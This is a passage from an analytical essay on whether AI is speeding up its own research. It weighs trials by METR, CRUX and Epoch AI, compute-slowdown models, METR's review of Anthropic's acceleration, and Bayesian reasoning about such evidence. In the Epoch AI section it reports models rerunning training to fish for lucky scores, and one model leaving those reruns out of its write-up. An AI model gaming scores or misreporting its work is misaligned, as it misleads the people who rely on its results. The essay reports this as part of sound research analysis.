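In Whitfill and Wu's model, a single success of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. If a run one-thousandth the size of the largest model predicts the result at full size, a company can do a thousand times as many useful experiments, but on fixed hardware that number stays fixed while the AI workforce keeps growing. The bottleneck loosens only if AI researchers learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs.

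The test would therefore have to be repeated. Experimenters could take a mixed set of methods and ask researchers to predict from small runs which ones would succeed at large scale. The set has to include some that failed at that scale, because the well-known methods are mostly ones that survived scaling. A year later, they would repeat the exercise with better AI and new methods. It would favour the believers if the runs needed for a given accuracy had shrunk from a thousandth of full size to a ten-thousandth, and the sceptics if they had stayed at a thousandth.

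The main obstacle is that checking a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model. Only a few companies could do it, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Outsiders could check the method on mid-sized models, but a sceptic could reasonably reply that it starts to fail at the next size up.

### Better data or better algorithms?

Ho and Whitfill say that an explosion in AI progress would look less likely if most algorithmic progress came from better data, because good data might be hard for AI to produce through more reasoning. Existing estimates of algorithmic progress come from statistical analysis of published models, whose developers changed the data and the algorithms together, so the two effects are hard to separate.

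An experimenter can separate the effects of data and algorithms by training models on all four combinations of old and new data with old and new algorithms. Suppose a model trained with the old data and algorithms needs 100 GPU-hours to reach some score. New data alone cuts this to 25, new algorithms alone cut it to 50, and the two together cut it to 10. On a log scale, data accounts for about 60% of the tenfold gain, algorithms for 30%, and the interaction between them for the remaining 10%.

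Such a result probably wouldn't separate the camps, because they disagree about who can make the data. A believer could accept the result and point out, as Ho and Whitfill do, that AI can filter data, write new problems and build training environments. A more informative trial would compare new data from human experts with data that AI produced on a fixed compute budget. Sceptics such as Patel, who expect models to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations, should predict that training on the AI's data gives little of the improvement that the experts' data gives. An AI that had learned from the experts' earlier work might only be reproducing it, so the trial should use a skill for which few demonstrations exist.

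### One task, two models

Researchers have completed some smaller experiments, mostly on whether AI can do the work an explosion would require of it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human work. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

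METR compared two models because comparing AI with no AI has become difficult. In February 2026, METR concluded that its trials with and without AI were probably missing the people who expected the most from AI, because they were reluctant to risk being assigned to work without it. (Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably deterred some people too.) Far fewer people will refuse to work with a slightly older model.

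This design measures only the 1.8-fold uplift from one model to another, so the total uplift from AI remains unknown. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a 1.8-fold rise in research labour with no extra compute would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.4. That would apply only if Fable 5 helped as much with the rest of research as with this task, and AI is best suited to well-defined, measurable problems like making a script run faster.

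Both camps expect a newer model to save time, so one such result has a likelihood ratio near 1, but a series of them could be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each index point raises research productivity by 9%, short of their 15% threshold. Trials like METR's could replace those reports. A 1.8-fold speed-up between two models would come to about 16% per point if they were four index points apart, but about 8% if they were eight points apart. Researchers would need to repeat the trials across many tasks, including vague ones, and check whether the gain per point was rising.

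### Handing over a whole research project

Narayanan and Kapoor lead CRUX, a project at Princeton that tested AI agents on vague tasks. Their collaborators hold a range of views on AI progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished research paper and asked that paper's human authors to grade the result, a method they call *shadow evaluation*. It is the closest anyone has come to the month-long, open-ended projects that METR's forecasters thought so informative.

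The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference whose reviewers don't know the source. This test is unreliable because other reviewers would have rejected about half the papers that one leading conference accepted. A company can also submit dozens of papers and report only the one that was accepted. Authors who have spent months on a question are harder to fool than conference reviewers, and the agent can't look up their unpublished answer.

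CRUX used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether a language model's personality could be broken down into separate traits and controlled by editing the model. The other was about an alarm for when a model that analyses tables of data became less accurate on new data. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further compute for experiments. The authors gave Claude's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

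Twelve collaborators had made predictions beforehand, though not all of them answered every question.

| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Would the paper earn at least a weak acceptance? | Median 30% | No, twice |
| Would it contain minor findings of interest to the authors? | Median 60% | Yes |
| Would the agent take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't? | 10 of 12 expected some | Yes |
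| Would it get stuck on technical errors? | 9 of 11 said yes | No, apart from one software bug that people fixed |
| Would it cherry-pick its results? | 7 of 11 said yes | Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of it |

The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own. But the agent studying personality settled on a method after five of the 42 hours it had planned for exploration. The agent designing the alarm rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours based on small or artificial datasets, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such alarm could work. AI reviewers kept telling both agents that their papers weren't good enough. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

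A second attempt at the alarm, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in much the same way, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues also tried a small version of the feedback loop by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of earlier failures and asking it to improve the agents' instructions and tools. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

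This is good evidence about what those models could do in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about self-acceleration. Suppose a believer had given the agents a 50% chance of an acceptance and a sceptic had given them 10%. A rejection is then 1.8 times as likely on the sceptic's view, which is less than 3 decibans of evidence. The second rejection adds little because the same model wrote both papers. An acceptance would have been 5 times as likely on the believer's view. The combination of strong engineering and poor judgement also fits what both camps expected, since they agreed that AI would manage lower-level research tasks first. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI might speed up research a great deal without ever running a whole project.

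The graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Narayanan, Kapoor and others in the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They disclose this, publish the reviews and logs, and invite adversarial collaborations on later rounds. Someone who expects runaway self-improvement soon might find a round more convincing if people who share that view had chosen the papers and set up the agents.

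Stronger models have come out since. METR (2026) evaluated one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Inventing a method the model has never seen

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method, a problem where a score could decide the result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a new way of training a model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing it.

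On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training. At equal training time, the gain from the method itself was 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

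Sol had behaved differently for CRUX, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. This may be because CRUX had asked for a sound paper, while Epoch AI had asked it to beat a score. If so, a company that wants AI to improve a benchmark score will have to spend more human time checking the results, which reduces the uplift.

Newer models had probably been trained on the human paper, so the test was no longer fair for them. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper, so having the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

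Other experiments seem to contradict this. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search beat a standard training method by 69.4% to 48.0%. AI agents have also done well in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. In Prime Intellect's version, the agents start from a recipe that takes 3,290 steps and know that a better method exists. The latest claimed record is 2,600 steps. These searches get a reliable score after every attempt and don't have to produce anything a researcher would call new. Epoch AI also started from a stronger baseline and excluded gains that came from luck or slower training.

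A sceptic shouldn't make too much of the 15%, because Owen and Bye chose a human method that had succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions. If the typical team also achieved 15%, that would suggest AI can match typical human researchers at this task. Fable 5's score is especially hard to interpret, because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

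Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with other inventions, and they think recent models already do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The trend should be more informative than any single score. If AI went from 15% to 100% of a typical human gain within a year, a sceptic who expects humans to remain the inventors for decades would have to explain that rise. Each new round needs a paper too recent for the models to have read, so the inventions will differ in difficulty. A high score on an easy invention could be mistaken for a breakthrough in AI ability.

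### When growth in compute slows

A slowdown in spending on chips may eventually provide a larger, natural experiment. Companies can't increase that spending severalfold every year forever. If progress is driven by inputs such as compute, it should slow when growth in compute slows.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out by how much. Their measure of progress, $Y$, is METR's time horizon for software tasks. It depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and software efficiency. In their model, researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, so efficiency grows at $r$ times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g_K$, effective compute grows at $(1+r)\,g_K$, and

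$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt}=\gamma\,(1+r)\,g_K$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. If $\gamma$ and $r$ stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen.

To check that $\gamma$ is roughly constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. A single slope fitted both families well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top of that range. They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend suggests. AI that succeeds on them 80% of the time would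 arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests.

The model is useful for putting a number on the input-driven view, but it can't be evidence against self-acceleration because it leaves out AI labour and so rules out a software explosion by assumption. Someone who expects an explosion should predict that once AI does most of the research, progress will continue at the same pace or speed up even as compute growth slows.

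People who expect milder self-acceleration can't predict that. Suppose AI does all the research, but compute keeps its two-thirds weight and $r$ is 0.96. AI labour now grows with both software efficiency and the number of chips, and in the long run efficiency grows at

$$g_S=\frac{r}{1-(1-\epsilon)\,r}\;g_K\approx1.4\,g_K$$

With compute growing at 1.3 a year, efficiency would rise about sixfold a year instead of threefold. But the growth rate of efficiency would still be proportional to that of compute, and would halve if compute growth halved. A slowdown would therefore be good evidence against an explosion, but almost no evidence about whether AI had sped up research. A burst of progress when automation arrived might also hide the effect of scarcer chips for a year or more.

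The reason compute growth slowed would also matter. If investors cut spending because new models had disappointed them, slow progress would have caused the slower compute growth, but the data would look much the same as if chips were the bottleneck. A war or an export ban that suddenly cut the supply of chips would be a cleaner test.

No slowdown has come yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. This difference already allows a rough version of the test. If progress were proportional to the growth rate of compute, Anthropic's models should be improving about a quarter faster than OpenAI's, since $\ln 4/\ln 3$ is 1.26. Companies learn from each other, which would shrink the gap, and they divide their compute differently between research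 and customers, which could shift it either way. If Anthropic's models were improving much more than a quarter faster, there would need to be another explanation, such as AI assistance.

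## What did METR find inside Anthropic, and whom did it move?

Anthropic had defined dramatic acceleration before METR's staff arrived in August 2026. As described earlier, its scaling policy, which links the company's safety precautions to its models' abilities, counts acceleration as dramatic if the pace is double the fastest earlier pace and AI is a plausible cause.

Each condition is weak evidence on its own. With the earlier figures of 90% and 40% for the chance of a measured doubling with and without self-acceleration, a doubling alone has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3. The second condition alone is even weaker, because AI writes nearly all of Anthropic's code and so looks like a plausible cause of almost any change. But suppose that, after a doubling, investigators rule out other causes 80% of the time if AI was responsible and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The chance of meeting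 both conditions is then 72% in the first case and 8% in the second, a ratio of 9. The evidence could be much weaker if investigators interpret "plausible" loosely. If they would accept AI as a plausible cause of 60% of the doublings that something else produced, the ratio falls to 3.

In August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in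 mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A cut-off at 2 turns an estimate that could easily be off by several tenths into a yes or a no. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed that threshold. In its filing to go public, the company wrote only that it "may imminently meet" it.

### What METR could see

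Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR calls this access "unprecedented" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It included separate measures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a model that didn't exist yet.

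METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the review, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter.

Anthropic also had interests at stake. It was about to sell shares to the public, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A finding that its models were improving twice as fast could help the sale. It could also help Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, but METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models. METR disclosed that one team member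 had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### A doubling with wide margins

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. To put released and unreleased models on one timeline, it could date each model by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which may be long before its public release, if it is released at all.

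Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that interpretation hard to defend. It also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

A jump could still explain part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one also fits well. dprkay guesses that progress ran about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones and are probably different versions of the same underlying models, in which case the graph has fewer independent observations than dots.

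| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with every developer's models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's versions with a separate jump | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, and no surprise at 1.3 or 3 |

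METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores are a better guide to its progress. The first explanation would bring the true acceleration closer to 1.4, and the public data can't rule it out.

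METR acknowledges that the baseline period, before October 2025, may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The scaling policy's threshold is twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much, so a doubling from a slow period might not meet it.

All of this concerns well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers. METR says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain, and Anthropic's models are already close to the top score on more and more of the tests. Even so, there is fairly good evidence that scores on such tasks are rising faster. Most of the estimates are well above 1, though METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

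### Why METR credited AI

METR calls the estimate that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration a guess with substantial uncertainty. The estimate applies to the acceleration at the time of the assessment. METR thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI is now mainly responsible for sustaining it.

METR reasoned partly by elimination. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious rival explanation. It also relied on interviews and internal measurements, most of which Anthropic removed before publication. Some of the evidence that remains supports other explanations. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor. Another researcher prefers an explanation that appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI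 factor]".

METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". This doesn't contradict the 80%, because a tool that can't run a research project may still let people finish one much sooner.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose when its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers progress faster.

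| Question | What outsiders can read | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Index scores, including some for unreleased models, and the estimates above | Key intermediate measures |
| What is causing it? | The estimate of 80%, the statement about training compute, and extracts from interviews | METR's reasons for the 80%, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of other factors |
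| Will it continue? | A statement that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months | The analysis of several specific bottlenecks, and details of forecasts |

The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared its main judgement about the pace, so even people with the same access were not unanimous.

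### A comparison with February

METR had less information when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

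METR mainly objected to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR reported finding six months later.

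The November assessment rests on better evidence, since a trend in test scores doesn't depend on how productive people feel. But the public still had to trust METR's interpretation of private data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February argument also relied heavily on private material, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, which the public had to trust Anthropic to interpret. METR is more credible than Anthropic here because it gains less from the answer and had recently rejected Anthropic's reasoning in public. It still faces some pressure, since it acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises redactions.

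### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but had no part in the project and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She mainly argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive.

If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Improving algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't change, the uplift to labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.

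The third step accounts for good ideas running out sooner when research goes faster. Suppose research input had to double every year to maintain the old pace. At twice that pace, it has to quadruple every year. If hiring and new chips supply only one doubling a year, the uplift from AI has to double every year as well. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the uplift is now about 10 times, and notes that Anthropic's staff report about 12.

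The agreement between 10 and 12 offers limited reassurance because the 12 comes from the kind of staff reports that METR criticised in February and that Greenblatt had already discounted for Mythos. The answer also depends on how much labour matters compared with compute. The second step gives 3.5 to 7.4 times with Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, and 8 to 27 times with the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill used.

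If labour is a poor substitute for compute, no uplift would be enough to explain the acceleration. With an elasticity of 0.5 and two-thirds of the weight on compute, even unlimited labour would speed up research by a factor of only 1.5. Someone who holds that view has to conclude that either AI didn't cause most of the acceleration or the compute for experiments also grew faster.

### Did the extra compute do it?

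Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes the second option. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also need compute to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce many more ideas worth testing, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb for combining labour and compute. If AI multiplies labour by $K$ and the company multiplies research compute by $K$ to match, then

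$$K^{0.55}\times K^{0.45}=K$$

and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Applied to METR's 80%, this leaves 44% for AI's direct help. AI alone would then have sped up progress by a factor of $2^{0.44}$, or about 1.36, instead of the 1.7 that the *AI 2027* team derived from the same report.

This argument relies on what a sensible company would do, and outsiders can't check it because they have no figures for Anthropic's research compute. It also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them worth buying, then without AI there would have been neither the ideas nor the extra chips, and METR's 80% could still be right. But if we want to know what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, we should count the compute separately. Tadepalli cares about that question because the answer affects whether regulators could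 slow AI progress by restricting research compute.

nostalgebraist disputes the cause more directly, in the argument described earlier that Anthropic is getting its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. METR's statement about training compute doesn't clearly exclude this, since a company can change how it uses compute without buying it any faster. METR did see Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning, so it may have had good reasons to reject the explanation, but if so they aren't public.

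### Who changed their minds

The largest published revisions came from people who already expected AI to accelerate its own progress. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the *AI 2027* team, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason the team moved its forecast to 2027. Their separate calculations range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate of AI's effect, and the latest from extrapolating staff-reported productivity gains.

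Mowshowitz accepted the findings but changed his views only slightly, because he had already made major updates. He was more surprised that others, including METR's own team, were surprised. Six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, whereas Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, accepts the doubling and METR's explanation of it, and thinks a fourfold and then an eightfold speed-up may follow. That would require compounding, which METR did not measure. Linch also sees the report as strong evidence that AI research is more like mathematics, where AI already excels, than like running a business. But this inference depends on the 80% figure, which Linch overstates as "almost all".

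Davidson (2026) gives the most careful published update in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation soon but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, and explained the difference by dividing the feedback loop into three stages.

- More capable models supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than before, because about two years' worth of progress on the index apparently produced a very large rise in labour.
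- More labour increases total research effort, unless a shortage of compute gets in the way. Here the change was slight. A doubling counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but not against the view that compute will limit progress at several times today's pace.
- More effort produces more capable models. This stage looked a bit stronger, since some of the recent gains seem to have come more easily than expected.

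Davidson's position softened within a week. In the version posted on 12 November, the doubling "rules out" strong bottleneck views that Davidson had seen economists endorse. By 18 November, it only "counts against" the most extreme one. Davidson also argued in the first version that anyone who doubts AI's role must believe research has become more productive for some other reason, because something has to explain the faster progress. In the second, Davidson added an exception for faster growth in hiring or in compute for experiments. Tadepalli's argument, published ten days later, falls within that exception.

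Salvaggio reports METR's figures and offers no others, but doubts that they are evidence of runaway improvement. Companies train their models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and the tests in the assessment are largely of that kind, so progress on them may not extend to the judgement that research requires. Salvaggio cites the CRUX experiment, in which AI agents did competent engineering but stuck with unpromising ideas. Salvaggio also expects AI systems left to improve themselves to converge on similar ideas unless something adds variety. The argument is a reasonable objection to extrapolating the doubling, but a weaker objection to the doubling itself, because people at Anthropic were still supplying the judgement.

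Salvaggio also mentions that, the week after METR published, Patel predicted that AI as good as the best human researchers at AI research was only a couple of months away. This is a striking change, because Patel had earlier given the sceptics one of their better arguments by stressing how many expert demonstrations models would need. METR's report was only one of several things that could have prompted the change.

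| | Has the pace roughly doubled? | Is AI the main cause? | Will it keep accelerating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Yes | Yes, relying on METR | Rapidly, if the gains compound |
| Lifland and colleagues | Yes | Yes, relying on METR | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Probably | Probably, with no clear bottleneck |
| Linch | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Davidson | Yes, taking METR at face value | Probably, but other inputs could matter | It could go either way |
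| Tadepalli | Accepts it for the argument | Less than half, after counting research compute | Depends partly on compute |
| nostalgebraist | Yes, for Anthropic | Suspects late reinforcement learning | Not on that explanation |
| dprkay | Perhaps only recently | Unsure | Perhaps |
| Salvaggio | Only on checkable tasks | Doesn't offer an alternative | Doubts it |

Most of the disagreement is now about the second and third questions. METR's figures make it harder for a sceptic to say of Anthropic what Naam said in September, that nothing was accelerating.

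### How strong is the evidence?

The report has very different implications for three claims: that AI helps AI researchers, that this help has markedly sped up progress, and that the effect compounds. The likelihood ratios below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Readers who disagree with the inputs can substitute their own.

| Claim | Ratio for someone who can read everything | Ratio for an outsider | Effect on an outsider |
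|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps AI researchers | 15 | 10 | From 99% to 99.9% |
| AI has markedly sped up Anthropic's progress | 10 | 5 | From 5% to 21% |
| The gains will compound into an explosion | 1.4 | 1.2 | From 20% to 23% |

The ratio is high for the first claim, because METR would have been very unlikely to credit AI with most of the acceleration if AI were useless to researchers. But nearly everyone already believed the claim, so the high ratio makes almost no difference to what people believe.

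For the second, suppose the alternatives are that AI alone has sped up progress by at least 1.5 times, or by less than 1.2 times. METR might measure a doubling 70% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second, given how many other causes there could be, which is a ratio of 2. The evidence about the cause has to supply the rest. Someone who could read all of it might find it five times as likely if AI were responsible, for a total of 10. (METR's admission that much of it has several plausible readings is a reason not to go higher.)

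Outsiders can see only the verdict, so they have to judge how often METR would reach it by mistake. If METR would credit AI 80% of the time when that is correct and 32% of the time when it isn't, the verdict has a ratio of 2.5 and the total is 5. A sceptic who starts at 5% would then move to 21%, compared with 34% after seeing the full evidence. A sceptic who thought METR would credit AI regardless would give the verdict a ratio of 1 and stop at about 10%. The redactions might make little difference to a believer who trusted METR completely. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report. A matching verdict from readers with no connection to METR would also recover some of the lost evidence.

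The third ratio is close to 1 because a first doubling fits both a loop that compounds and one that fizzles. If a doubling at this stage is 70% likely in the first case and 50% likely in the second, the ratio is 1.4. Someone who rejected an explosion only because they thought a shortage of compute already made extra labour nearly useless should change their view by more than that. But they would need to know whether the compute for experiments had grown, and which bottlenecks METR had looked for and not found. Anthropic removed the analysis of several bottlenecks, so an outsider has good reason to stay close to their original view.

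## How would a test that both camps accept be written?

Anthropic set its threshold in advance, yet people still disagree about whether the company has crossed it. Any test depends on side assumptions, and someone who dislikes the result can reject one of those assumptions instead of giving up their main belief.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. A prediction can be derived from a theory only by adding assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and whatever else could affect the result. If the prediction fails, either the theory or one of those assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell which from the failure alone.

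Blaming a side assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers suspected an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They explained Mercury's deviation the same way but never found the planet, because this time Newton's theory was wrong. The two explanations seemed equally good at first, and astronomers could tell them apart only by searching for the planets.

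### Where the blame goes

One example from Toner and colleagues is an AI that struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AI's general ability is rising fast and, separately, 60% sure that the software tools are good enough to let it show. If both are true, a new model should pass a computer-use test 95% of the time, and otherwise only 10% of the time. If the model fails, then by Bayes' rule this person's confidence in the tools should fall from 60% to 27%, but their confidence in fast-rising ability only from 80% to 63%. Blaming mainly the tools is reasonable, and it protects the belief that ability is rising fast.

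Now suppose the two sides had first run a simple check on the tools, perhaps by having a person do the same tasks through the same interface, and were 95% sure they worked. The same failure would then cut confidence in fast-rising ability from 80% to 29%, because it would be much harder to blame on the tools.

Sceptics can also excuse the automation of more research tasks by saying that these were the easy ones, which people could clearly describe and assess. Toner and colleagues point out that if no bottleneck has appeared, it is hard to know whether none exists or whether it hasn't slowed progress yet. A sceptic could make this excuse testable by sorting a hundred research tasks into easy and hard before the test begins. The excuse would hold if AI took over the easy tasks and stalled on the hard ones, but fail if it took over both at about the same rate. A sceptic who expects the important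 work to keep changing could reserve the right to add, say, ten new tasks halfway through.

### Other ways to avoid a result

People can also argue about wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, after one of Anthropic's indicators came out at 1.97, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The comparison period also causes confusion, since Cotra describes METR's baseline as the previous twelve months and Mowshowitz gives it as March 2024 to October 2025.

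"Uplift" is just as ambiguous. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt asks what it would mean for Mythos to make Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI help if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. Cotra uses a similar definition and warns against treating a tenfold uplift as ten times as many staff, because a team of ten gets much less than ten times as much done as one person. An employee who answers "4x" with extra staff in mind is reporting a smaller benefit than Greenblatt's definition describes.

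Companies can influence some measurements. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, but a test based on lines would give it a reason to. Todd likes revenue because it is the hardest measure to game, but it is also one of the least diagnostic, since popular coding tools would raise it even if AI weren't speeding up its own progress.

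A company can also keep the evidence private, as Anthropic did with most of what METR found informative. Critics then can't check the result, and believers can assume that the private evidence is even stronger.

### How the source limits the evidence

Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. The outlet also notes that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public.

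Suppose a company would publish a striking report 90% of the time if AI progress is self-accelerating. If progress is input-driven, the company would still publish one 20% of the time, because it might pick a flattering test or mistake a lucky run for a trend. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and a sceptic who starts at 5% should move to 19%. A report of a fiftyfold gain should move the sceptic further than a report of a doubling only if the company would be less likely to make the bigger claim by mistake.

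In general, let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities of the event itself under self-acceleration and input-driven progress. If the source reports the event with probability $h$ when it has happened and $f$ when it hasn't, the ratio for the report is

$$\frac{p_1h+(1-p_1)f}{p_0h+(1-p_0)f}\;\le\;\frac{h}{f}$$

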